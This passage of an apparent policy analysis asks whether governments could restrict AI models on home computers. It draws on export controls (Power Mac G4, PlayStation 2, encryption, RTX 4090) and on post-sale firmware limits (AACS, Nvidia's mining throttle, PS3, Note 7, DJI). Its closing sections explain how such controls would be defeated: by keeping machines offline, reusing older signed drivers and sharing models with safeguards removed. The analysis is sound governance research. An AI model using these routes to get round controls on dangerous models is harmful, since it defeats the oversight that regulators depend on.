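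Growing sales slow the turnover further, because most of the stock is young when the rule begins. Gartner's figures for AI PCs were about 21 million in 2023 and 43 million in 2024, with a projection of 77.8 million for 2025. If 2026 sales equal those of 2025, and a rule takes effect at the end of the year, only the machines sold in 2023 will have reached the age of six by the end of 2029. The share of the old stock still in use will be

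(43 + 77.8 + 77.8) ÷ (21 + 43 + 77.8 + 77.8) ≈ 90%

The same arithmetic applies to any type of device whose sales have recently taken off. A government that acts early in a product's growth faces fewer devices already in use, but has to wait longer for them to wear out.

Old devices also become more capable as the models they can run improve. If home-size models stay 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, a machine bought just before a rule takes effect at the end of 2026 could, by the end of 2029, run models that match the best of late 2028 to mid-2029. By then the rule would have changed at most half of the PCs in use, and the rest could do things that no computer could do when the rule began.

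PC shipments fell 21% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (Kang, 2026), and Counterpoint Research expected the decline to reach 27% in the fourth. Manufacturers have shifted memory production towards AI data centres, making memory scarce and expensive and raising the price of PCs. Part of the fall is probably also due to a strong 2025, when many people bought new PCs before Microsoft ended support for Windows 10.

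A slump of this kind before a rule takes effect makes the government's task easier. Manufacturers ship roughly 250 million PCs in a normal year, so a 21% fall lasting a full year would mean about 50 million fewer new machines in use. Some buyers are only waiting for prices to drop, and if a rule began in the meantime, it would cover their next computer. Expensive memory also encourages manufacturers to install less, which limits the models new machines can run. The effect resembles a mild cap on memory that will end when supply recovers.

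After a rule takes effect, slow sales work against it. Suppose the number of PCs in use stays the same while shipments remain 21% below their normal level. Owners would have to keep their machines for an average of 6 ÷ 0.79 = 7.6 years, and the share of the old stock remaining after three years would rise from 50% to

1 − 0.79 × 3/6 ≈ 61%

A strict rule could itself cause such a slump. If new computers could not run the models people wanted, those who cared most about running models locally would keep their old machines or buy second-hand ones, and some would stock up before the rule took effect. The devices that most worried the government would therefore stay in use longest.

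The same calculation applies to a rule that requires controls in new devices. With steady sales and six-year lifetimes, it takes 4.8 years for 80% of PCs in use to have the controls. If sales stay 21% lower, it takes about six years.

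## How export controls have treated consumer products

A cap on the speed or memory of new devices would have to stay in place as ordinary products improved. No government has set such a cap for domestic buyers, but several have used technical limits to decide which goods companies may export. In three well-known cases around 2000, these limits applied to mass-market products, and each time the government relaxed them. The United States has applied its AI chip rules more firmly to one gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090.

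### Apple's Power Mac G4

In the 1990s the United States rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The general export limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994 and 2,000 in 1996 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). From 1996 the rules also depended on the destination. Close allies needed no licence, while states such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. Most arguments concerned "Tier 3", a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

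An American company needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in a Tier 3 country, or one above 7,000 MTOPS to any buyer there. In 1997 Congress also required sellers to notify the Commerce Department before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the seller had to apply for a licence.

In mid-1999 a desktop PC with Intel's Pentium III processor reached about 1,300 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association. Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on August 31. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, lists the G4's 400 MHz processor at 2,469 MTOPS and a new AMD processor for PCs at 2,130, both above the export control threshold.

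Apple turned the restriction into an advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer and a narrator said the government had classified it as a weapon. Steve Jobs, who ran the company, said Apple was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide", according to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*. Both statements were exaggerated. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* explains that the law covered civilian goods, including the G4, that could add to a country's military potential. A civilian in a Tier 3 country could also buy a G4 if no department objected.

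For a consumer product, the notice requirement for Tier 3 countries was nearly as bad as a ban. GAO counted 4,092 approved exports of high-performance computers to those countries between November 1997 and August 1999, or about 190 a month. That pace suited servers, but not the G4, which Apple wanted to sell in shops. The G4 was missing when Apple presented its new products in Hong Kong in October 1999. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) blamed the American rules, although Hong Kong was in the less restricted Tier 2, where the notice requirement did not apply.

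The government decided to relax the rule before the G4 went on sale. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), issued at the start of August, raised the threshold for requiring notice from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. Congress required a waiting period of about six months, so the change did not take effect until January 23, 2000. The old rule therefore restricted the G4 for just under five months.

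The bureau's reason was that machines up to 6,500 MTOPS had become so widely available that they were "uncontrollable", not that they were harmless. According to GAO, the White House conceded that computers at every level had significant military uses. Some engineers were using machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS to design combat aircraft and develop submarine-hunting sensors.

GAO objected that nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Officials had raised the limit for civilian buyers to 12,300 MTOPS, partly because they said computers with eight processors were or soon would be common, but manufacturers had introduced the relevant Intel models only that summer. Buyers also had to go back to the manufacturer to add processors. The Commerce Department replied that the terms required judgement.

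The limit kept rising. The table shows the level above which any sale to a Tier 3 country needed a licence.

| Date of decision | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The notice threshold rose 27-fold in two and a half years, much faster than desktop computers improved. Some of the increase was unavoidable, because by 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS and the old requirement would have covered nearly all of them. But the last increase was meant for servers with 32 Itanium processors, which officials expected to be sold widely in early 2002. GAO found that this "has not materialized" and that the increase was not adequately justified, according to IT World Canada. Officials had applied reasoning that made sense for desktops to large business machines that few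 customers had bought.

The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) also replaced the government's performance measure, MTOPS, with one based on arithmetic with numbers of 64 bits or more. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the new formula was little use for measuring AI chips, and regulators later needed another.

### Sony's PlayStation 2

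Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in Japan on March 4, 2000 and shipped 1.4 million in a month, according to Widescreen Review's *Japan Slaps Export Controls On PlayStation2* (2000). The games journalist Quang Hong reported that Japan's trade ministry restricted the console's export twice. In early March the ministry required a special permit because of the console's encryption technology, and in April it added further controls because it believed someone could adapt the components for weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* quoted Japanese newspapers as saying the console processed images quickly enough to resemble a missile guidance system.

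Japanese law required a licence to export possible military technology worth more than $472, so any shipment of more than one console would have needed one. The rule was written for specialised equipment, but it would have applied to almost every commercial shipment of games consoles.

The ministry reversed course within days. On April 19, Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) quoted the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya: "It is, after all, a general-purpose product". Officials could put the console in a different category without raising any limit. By May, Sony had permission to export it, with some restrictions on destination, according to Make Tech Easier. American and European shops were not due to sell it until the autumn, so the controls probably cost Sony little.

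Make Tech Easier also doubts the comparison with a supercomputer. The console had a high peak speed for certain calculations but lacked a supercomputer's memory and scientific software. Judging by peak speed alone can overstate the danger of a consumer device, and it can also miss what makes a device useful, as the AI chip rules later showed.

### Strong encryption

The American limits on encryption lasted much longer. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. For years the government generally allowed companies to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. In December 1996 it raised the limit to 56 bits, and removed the limit for products that gave a third party a spare key that the authorities could obtain. It had earlier promoted a similar idea with the Clipper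 chip, which it had designed for telephones.

Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but export limits affected them too. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to make one product for the United States and a weaker one for export. The government, which had chosen not to restrict encryption at home, counted on this and used export rules to influence what American shops sold.

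The policy weakened as computers became fast enough to break the permitted keys. In January 1997 a 40-bit key was broken in three and a half hours, and a 56-bit key was later broken in less than a day. Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption that American companies could not export. A George Washington University study in June 1999 found more than 800 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Software companies complained of lost sales, and privacy groups opposed government access to spare keys. Law enforcement agencies admitted that they could not keep strong encryption from everyone, but argued that few people were using it yet and that the rules could still slow its spread.

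The US government lifted most of its limits on encryption exports in January 2000. Commerce Secretary William Daley said the new rules reflected "marketplace realities", according to USIS's *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules* (2000). Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to private buyers abroad, usually after a single government review. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), they could also sell "retail" products to foreign governments. Officials classified products as retail based on their sales volume, how they were distributed, whether buyers could modify them and how much support buyers needed. Seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained off limits.

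The exemption for retail encryption products was more durable than a higher limit on encryption strength would have been. Officials had to revise the performance limit in the computer rules whenever desktops caught up with it, but a retail product stayed exempt however strong its encryption became, as long as it was still the kind of product people bought in shops. The drawback is that such an exemption covers more products as the market grows. If a government treated AI-capable devices the same way, their popularity would keep them outside the rules.

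Software makers had built support for the weakened encryption into products that websites used to secure their connections, and much of that support remained many years after the limits ended. In 2015 security researchers found that attackers could exploit it to read supposedly protected traffic. The flaws affected up to 37% of the secure web servers that browsers trusted, according to InfoconDB's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*. About a year later, 16% were still vulnerable to one of the three known attacks. J. Alex Halderman, one of the researchers, told The Daily Dot that one of the flaws was a direct result of weakening cryptography.

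In this case, a restriction remained in products already in use after the government had abandoned it, which is a less familiar kind of lock-in. The same could happen with controls built into AI chips. If a legislature repealed the controls, they would remain in the hardware, and anyone who found a flaw could use it against the chips' owners.

### The RTX 4090 and rule 3A090

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls today, issued its first broad rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022 and revised it a year later. The rule's main entry, numbered 3A090, defines which chips need permission. It uses a measure called total processing performance:

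total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The rule counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Multiplying the number of operations per second by the number of bits lets officials compare chips that do the same work at different levels of precision. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 times 16, or about 15,800.

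The 2022 version applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at high speed. It did not cover gaming cards, which lacked the fast connections. Nvidia kept selling data-centre chips to China by making versions with slower connections. The bureau ended this in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. The revised rule covers any chip that scores at least 4,800, and any that scores at least 1,600 with a performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. A second group with lower density faces lighter requirements.

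Many gaming cards would have met the density test. The rule therefore exempts chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, as long as they score below 4,800. Above that level a gaming card is covered like any other chip. The RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285

In October 2023, the RTX 4090 was the only Nvidia gaming card with a total processing performance above the new US export control threshold of 4,800. The next model down, the RTX 4080, scores about 3,100.

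| Chip | Market | Score | Treatment for sale to China from late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centres | 15,800 | Licence, normally refused |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | Advance notice or a licence |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming, in China | 4,707 | Exempt |
| RTX 4080 | Gaming | 3,100 | Exempt, but covered if sold for data centres |

As a concession for gaming cards above the limit, the bureau let exporters give 25 days' notice of a sale to China, and officials would then decide whether the sale needed a licence. The procedure resembles the one for the Power Mac G4 in Tier 3 countries and was no better suited to mass sales. Nvidia instead released the RTX 4090 D in China at the end of 2023. It had 14,592 active processing cores, compared with 16,384 in the original RTX 4090, which lowered its score by about 11%, to just under the limit.

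The 4090 D does less arithmetic per second than the original 4090, but it has the same 24 GB of memory and the same memory speed, so it can run the same AI models at home at nearly the same pace. The rule limited arithmetic speed, which matters more for training. To restrict local inference, a government would have to limit memory, which would affect a different set of products, including laptops with large shared memories that do much less arithmetic than a gaming card.

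Nvidia again made a slower version for China in its next generation of consumer graphics cards. In January 2025 it launched the RTX 5090 in most countries and the RTX 5090 D, which does AI arithmetic more slowly, in China. In August it replaced the RTX 5090 D with a version that had 24 GB of memory instead of 32. By then the American government had also begun to require licences for some data-centre chips based on their memory speed.

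In January 2026 the bureau loosened the rules for data-centre chips. It had normally refused to let companies sell the stronger ones to China, but it would now review applications case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 and its memory transferred less than 6,500 GB a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions. The exporter must show that American customers will not go short, that the buyer has adequate security and checks its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. For any given chip, the total computing capacity sold to China may not exceed half of that sold to American customers.

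These conditions are designed for large orders, and the change left the 4,800 limit for gaming cards in place. As a result, a Chinese company could apply to buy a chip with about three times the RTX 4090's score, while the RTX 4090 still could not go on general sale in China. The bureau could have raised the limit for consumer cards, as its predecessor did for the Power Mac, but it loosened the conditions on chips for large buyers instead.

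Several things may explain why export controls restricted the 4090 more than the G4. Few gamers needed Nvidia's most expensive card, and Nvidia could satisfy most Chinese buyers with a slightly slower one. In 1999 officials thought that similar computers would soon be widely available, whereas in 2023 most of the world's best AI chips, for games or data centres, came from a single American company. AI companies could also use the 4090 by putting several in one server. These conditions could all change. If Chinese manufacturers start selling comparable cards, the bureau will face the argument about foreign competition that software companies made about encryption.

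### Sales abroad and devices at home

Export rules restrict what a company may send across a border. Americans could always buy the G4, strong encryption and the RTX 4090, and a Chinese gamer who had bought a 4090 before the rule changed could keep using it. The limits on encryption still affected American buyers indirectly, because companies preferred to make one version for everyone. Nvidia could avoid this with gaming cards by switching off part of the same chip to make a slower version for export.

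Governments have occasionally pursued individual computers after export. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a Sun Microsystems computer that was found at a Chinese military research institute in 1997 and returned to the United States that November. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and after two years of negotiations agreed to move them to a nearby commercial centre. Both cases involved diplomacy between governments over a few large machines in known places.

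Routine checks were much less successful. Congress had ordered officials to verify where high-performance computers went after sale to Tier 3 countries, but by January 2002 about 700 inspections were outstanding. Some were for computers no longer powerful enough to need controls, and China was refusing access to some of the advanced ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same weakness in the present rules. They depend on officials being able to check how buyers use chips, notice when chips pass through third countries and stop buyers from combining weaker ones, but they give officials no way to do any of this. Proposals to have exported chips report their location are meant to fill part of that gap.

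A domestic limit on new devices would avoid some of these problems, since a government can inspect its own shops and factories. But it would be harder politically, because it would inconvenience the government's own voters, whereas the RTX 4090 rule mostly inconvenienced people in other countries.

The 1999 reasoning would also apply differently to domestic rules. Export controls are meant to preserve a lead over other countries, so they lose their purpose once those countries have equivalent machines. A domestic rule against dangerous uses of AI would still have a purpose, possibly a stronger one, if millions of people owned capable devices. If officials treated wide availability as a sufficient reason to give up, the number of devices already in use would decide the matter. In 1999 GAO recommended defining "widely available" and "controllability" before the next increase. A legislature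 could do the same for AI-capable devices by deciding in advance how many machines, of what ability, would make a limit on new sales pointless.

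## Copy protection and firmware updates on devices already sold

Export controls do little about devices that people already own. Manufacturers have tried to control products after sale more often than governments have. Film studios and electronics companies have tried for decades to control what disc players will play. Makers of phones, games consoles and drones have since used software updates to add restrictions, remove features and, in one case, switch off an entire product. Some of these measures reached nearly every device, and others failed within weeks.

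### How a manufacturer changes a device it has sold

Many devices accept new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. The manufacturer holds a secret number, the private key, and builds the matching public key into the device as its root of trust, the fixed point on which its other security checks rest. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the file, h, and uses the private key to turn it into a signature, s. The device computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the signature. In RSA, a common method, the two calculations are:

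signing: s = hᵈ mod n

checking: sᵉ mod n = h

The numbers n and e are public, d is the private key, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. In a toy example with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a fingerprint of 5 gives the signature 5⁷ mod 33 = 14, and the device confirms that 14³ mod 33 = 5. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out d from the public numbers. If someone alters the file, its fingerprint no longer matches the signature, so the device rejects it.

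A signature proves that the manufacturer approved a file, but not that the file is the latest version. An old version will still install unless the device also stores a minimum version number and rejects anything earlier. A signature also doesn't force owners to install an update. If they decline it or keep the device offline, the device stays as it was. Manufacturers therefore penalize refusal, for example by barring out-of-date devices from online services.

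*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a stronger control for data-centre AI chips. Each chip would need an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. Without renewal the chip would stop working, whereas an ordinary device keeps working if its owner does nothing.

### DVD and Blu-ray

Film studios had a harder problem than phone makers have today, because many companies made disc players and most of the players never went online. On a DVD, the studio encrypts the film with a key, K. Manufacturers build their own secret keys into their players, and the disc carries a copy of K encrypted under each of those keys:

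E(k₁, K), E(k₂, K), E(k₃, K), ...

A player that holds k₂ decrypts the second entry, obtains K and plays the film. If k₂ leaks, the studios can leave that entry off every new disc, a step called revocation. Discs already sold still carry the entry, so anyone with the leaked key can keep copying them. Revocation also stops honest owners of players that rely on k₂ from watching new films.

DVDs went on sale in the United States in 1997. Their copy protection failed in October 1999, when a free program for decrypting them appeared on the internet. The failure soon exposed so many players' keys that revoking them all would have made ordinary players useless for new films. Studios kept the old system, so people could copy new DVDs as easily as old ones.

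Blu-ray and its rival, HD DVD, arrived in 2006 with a newer copy-protection system called AACS, whose designers had planned for leaks. Less than a year later, in January and February 2007, keys taken from software that played discs on PCs reached the internet, according to TechRadar's *Spanner in works for Blu-ray, HD DVD hackers*. The licensing body, AACS LA, expired the keys of the affected programs and had their makers offer new ones through an online update. The makers could see whether customers had updated before discs carrying the revocation went on sale.

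Anyone who skipped the update could no longer play new discs in the affected programs, though Fox News reported that stand-alone players would work as before. EFF, a digital-rights group, quoted a journalist who called revocation "a blunt instrument" because it affected everyone who used the programs, including people who had never copied a film.

*AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), from Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, reported that the repaired protection had failed again by May 2007. CITP had predicted this a month earlier in *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated*. Each time attackers obtained new keys, they could decrypt every disc released up to then, so revoking keys was worthwhile only if attackers were slow to obtain new ones. CITP guessed that they would need about three weeks.

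The benefit can be calculated. Suppose the licensing body issues new keys every T weeks, attackers need r weeks to extract them, and studios release films evenly over the cycle. A film released on the first day has r weeks of protection, and a film released after week r has none. The average is

r² ÷ 2T

If, for illustration, r = 3 and the cycle is 12 weeks, the average delay is 9 ÷ 24 = 0.375 weeks, or less than three days. A delay that short still helps a studio somewhat, because studios earn much of a film's income soon after release. It would help less against a dangerous AI model, since the harm such a model can do doesn't fade after its first few weeks.

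According to CDRinfo, AACS LA also had the stronger power to stop a PC program from playing films that people had already bought, and it could disable disc drives already on the market by revoking their keys. New discs could carry these orders, so they could reach a drive in a computer with no internet connection. CDRinfo thought that revoking drives would be extremely risky because early buyers would complain, so AACS LA had a commercial reason not to do it.

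### The law behind the locks

Congress expected copy protection to sometimes fail, and in 1998 it passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 1201 makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024) lists books, films, video games and computer software among the works covered. The act also bans the supply of tools for breaking such protection. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each violation, and someone who breaks the law wilfully for profit faces up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence.

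Film studios sued a hackers' magazine under Section 1201 for publishing the DVD program and won in 2000, but the program kept circulating. The law could deter companies from openly selling copying tools, which probably kept many ordinary owners from using them, but a court order could not remove copies of the program that people had already downloaded.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can also exempt particular uses that the ban would otherwise obstruct. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that in the current round the office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and plans to recommend renewing all but one. Opponents challenged the remaining exemption, on repairing medical devices, so it must go through a full review along with the new proposals. The public can comment on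 these until March 2027, and the renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. An exemption allows someone to break a lock but does not allow others to supply tools for doing so.

Because almost every device now contains copyrighted software, section 1201 affects products that have nothing to do with films. For example, some 3D printers have locks that reject other companies' printing materials. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026), Weinberg describes asking the office to renew an exemption that lets owners break these locks. Nobody opposed the request, and in October the office announced that it intended to renew the exemption. Another exemption lets people unlock their phones to install software that the manufacturer has not approved.

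If a government required graphics cards to block certain AI models, and locked firmware enforced the rule, an owner who broke the lock would probably violate section 1201 of US copyright law. The law would help less if the restriction were inside the model. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused researchers an exemption to test the trustworthiness of AI systems. An official explained that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The law also wouldn't help against someone who ran an unrestricted model on an unlocked computer, because there would be no lock to break.

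The timetable is also slow for AI. NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency that advises on the exemptions, noted that the process could not consider new problems until 2027 at the earliest. Home computers went through several generations of models in that time. If a government relied on section 1201 to protect AI restrictions, researchers might wait years for clear permission to look for flaws in them.

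### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The nearest precedent for restricting AI on home computers is Nvidia's attempt to discourage people from using its gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned coins by having graphics cards repeat one calculation as fast as possible. In early 2021 they were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the RTX 3060, due on February 25, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed.

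PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported that Nvidia did not slow the cards miners already owned. The limit on Ethereum mining with the RTX 3060 depended partly on the card's driver, the software through which a computer's operating system controls the card. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021) warned in February that a single altered driver would remove the limit from every RTX 3060.

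Within three weeks of the launch, Nvidia mistakenly released such a driver itself, giving developers and Windows testers a version without most of the limit. Nvidia withdrew it, but people had already made copies. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and that it had no expiry date. An RTX 3060 earned around $5 a day at full speed, so miners had a good reason to keep the driver. The damage was smaller than it might have been because the driver worked only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and some of the card's other checks still worked.

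In May 2021 Nvidia began shipping a revised RTX 3060 and added its limit on Ethereum mining to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which had gone on sale in late 2020 without it. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, said that the new cards would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label and that the change would not apply to cards already purchased. According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, the new firmware would not work with drivers older than a set version. Nvidia had closed the loophole only on cards it had not yet sold. It never limited the $1,500 RTX 3090, which was a less profitable purchase for miners.

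Nvidia's improved limit on cryptocurrency mining lasted about a year. In May 2022 the mining software company NiceHash said it could remove the limit entirely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Notebookcheck reported that a later Nvidia driver restored the limit, holding cards to 50 to 70% of their full mining speed. Miners could avoid it by keeping the older driver.

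On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a method that does not need graphics cards, and Nvidia removed its mining limit the next month. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a similar currency before and after the change. The card's speed rose from 75 million to more than 103 million calculations a second, so the old driver had still been slowing it by about 27%. Skilled miners could avoid the limit, but it continued to affect owners who did nothing to get around it.

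Nvidia had its own reasons for wanting the limit on mining. Smith points out that the company sold separate chips for mining and hoped to avoid a repeat of 2018, when miners sold off used gaming cards after a boom ended. Ethereum mining was also unusually easy to recognise, because it consisted almost entirely of reading from random places in memory. Smith never saw the limit slow anything else.

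AI models would be harder to single out. Nvidia's gaming features also use AI, including DLSS, which sharpens images. A limit on all AI arithmetic could slow these features, while a limit on only dangerous models would require distinguishing one model's multiplications from another's. Nvidia chose a general limit when it adapted a gaming card to American export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reported that the RTX 5090 D had almost 23% less AI performance than the standard card but kept most of its other specifications. A forum leak described in Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* suggested that the card could not work alongside a second one. If so, Nvidia also built in a crude control on clusters before selling the card.

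### PlayStation 3, Galaxy Note 7 and DJI drones

Other manufacturers have changed products that people already owned. Sony's early PlayStation 3 consoles had a feature called Other OS, which let owners install Linux and use the console as an ordinary computer. The U.S. Air Force was one user, according to Consumerist's *Judge Rejects Settlement In PlayStation 3 “Other OS” Lawsuit*. On April 1, 2010, Sony, citing security, released a firmware update that removed the feature.

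Owners could refuse the update, but Digital Trends explains that they then lost access to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, and could not run games or play videos that required newer firmware. This was a big loss for someone who had bought the console mainly for games, while someone who used it only as a Linux computer could skip the update.

Some owners modified their consoles to restore Other OS. In 2011 Sony banned people with modified consoles from its services and sued several of them, partly under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to Linux Journal's *Sony Settles in Linux Battle*. One defendant, George Hotz, had published a way to restore the feature and agreed in a settlement not to hack Sony products again.

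Other owners sued Sony in a class action, claiming that it had advertised a feature and then removed it. A court dismissed the case in 2011, but an appeals court revived the false-advertising claims in January 2014, according to Truth in Advertising. In 2016 Sony agreed to pay $55 to each buyer who had used Linux on the console and $9 to those who had relied on the feature when buying it or had otherwise lost out. The judge rejected that settlement, and the parties replaced it with one worth $3.75 million in total, Top Class Actions reported. The settlement was a modest cost for Sony, came about seven years after it removed the feature from consoles around the world, and did not lead it to restore the feature.

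Samsung had a much better reason to interfere with its customers' devices, because batteries in its Galaxy Note 7 phones could overheat and catch fire. In September 2016 the company recalled 1 million of the phones in the United States after 92 reports of overheating, including 26 of burns (Fortune, 2016). For South Koreans who ignored the recall, it prepared an update that would stop the battery from charging beyond 60% (Lee, 2016, *Samsung's quick fix for Galaxy Note 7 is no full recharge*).

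By early November 2016, owners had returned about 85% of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones, according to Weiss (2016), in *Samsung*. By December 9, owners in the United States had returned over 93%, and Samsung (2016) announced an update that would stop the remaining phones there from charging or working as mobile devices. It began sending out the update on December 19. In South Korea, Samsung recovered almost 97% of the phones before it disabled charging altogether in March 2017, according to SamMobile's *Samsung will completely disable Galaxy Note 7 battery charging later this month* (2017).

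These shares are unusually high for a recall, but refunds, exchanges and the fear of fire had brought back most of the phones before Samsung disabled any. The final update was for the small share of owners who had held out for months, though 7% of just the first million American phones is 70,000.

In 2013 the Chinese drone maker DJI began keeping its drones away from airports, a limit it later removed. Each drone compares its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and will not enter them (Fortune, 2015). In November 2015 DJI announced a "mandatory" update, due that December, to extend the system.

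On January 13, 2025, DJI changed its restricted zones in the United States to warnings. It had made a similar change in the European Union the year before. DJI (2025) said its apps would now show official Federal Aviation Administration data, and in a follow-up statement it described the old system as voluntary and educational. The timing drew criticism. A week earlier, a small DJI drone had damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). The old system had covered drones of that size, and their owners can switch off the radio signal that identifies a drone to the authorities.

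### Why some limits held and others failed

| Case | Does the device need the maker's servers? | Does the owner gain by refusing the update? | Does the maker want the limit? | Does one failure free every copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blu-ray software | No, but new discs carry the changes | Only someone who copies old discs | Yes | Yes, for all discs sold so far |
| Nvidia mining limit | No | Yes, through mining income | Until September 2022 | Yes, for every original RTX 3060 |
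| PlayStation 3 | For online play | Yes, if Linux matters more than new games | Yes | A published method helps any owner who uses it |
| Galaxy Note 7 | No, but updates arrive over the phone's connection | Very little | Yes | No, each owner must avoid the update |
| DJI no-fly zones | For new maps and app updates | Yes, to fly in closed areas | Until 2024 in the EU and 2025 in the US | Yes, when DJI itself dropped them |

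Conditions strongly favoured the Note 7 update, because phones are usually online and owners who refused the update kept a fire hazard and missed a refund. Far more owners would refuse to comply with a rule that took away something they valued, so a government could not expect to reach 93% of devices just because Samsung did.

Whether owners install an update depends largely on what else they want from the device. Sony could not force anyone to install its update, but most people had bought a PlayStation 3 to play new games, which increasingly required the new firmware. Nvidia had less to withhold because miners did not care about new games, and an old driver mined as well as a new one.

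A limit also depends on the manufacturer's continued support. Nvidia and DJI dropped their limits when they no longer saw a use for them, and DJI needed no regulator's permission because its no-fly zones were not legally required. A legal duty to keep a limit would prevent this, but a manufacturer that loses sales because of the limit may do no more than the law requires, as Nvidia did with the RTX 4090 D.

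The worst failures were those where people could share a workaround. One signed driver worked on every original RTX 3060, and a leaked Blu-ray key opened every disc sold up to that point. By contrast, a Note 7 owner who kept the phone offline did not help anyone else. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by giving each device its own secret, so that a leak from one does not expose the others.

### An offline computer running a downloaded model

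A desktop PC with a 24 GB graphics card and a 15 GB model file on its disk does badly on all four tests. The model needs no server, so the owner can unplug the network cable and keep using it without receiving updates. Blu-ray's licensing body could send orders to offline drives through the new films people kept buying. People also keep downloading new models, but open-weight models come from many developers with no common licensing body. The programs that run them are mostly open source, so someone could remove a built-in restriction and share the modified version.

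An owner who wants an unrestricted model would benefit from refusing a restrictive driver, as miners did. Refusing has some drawbacks, because new games and some new models need newer drivers, and security flaws build up in old software. But the owner can keep one machine offline for AI and use another for everything else.

Manufacturers would have little reason to want a limit on running AI models. Nvidia objected to cryptocurrency miners partly because they made its cards scarce for gamers and might later flood the second-hand market, but it advertises to people who run AI at home. A government could order Nvidia to build a restriction into every new driver, but older signed drivers would still work on any card whose firmware does not check for a minimum version. Once one person had saved an old driver, or a model with its safeguards removed, everyone else could copy it.

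Phones are easier to regulate after sale. CNAS notes that security features in the iPhone's chips already keep unauthorised applications off it. Owners need their phones online, and updates usually install themselves. If a government ordered Apple and Google to block a particular model, the order would probably take effect on most phones. Laptops fall in between, since Windows updates by default but many owners could install another operating system.

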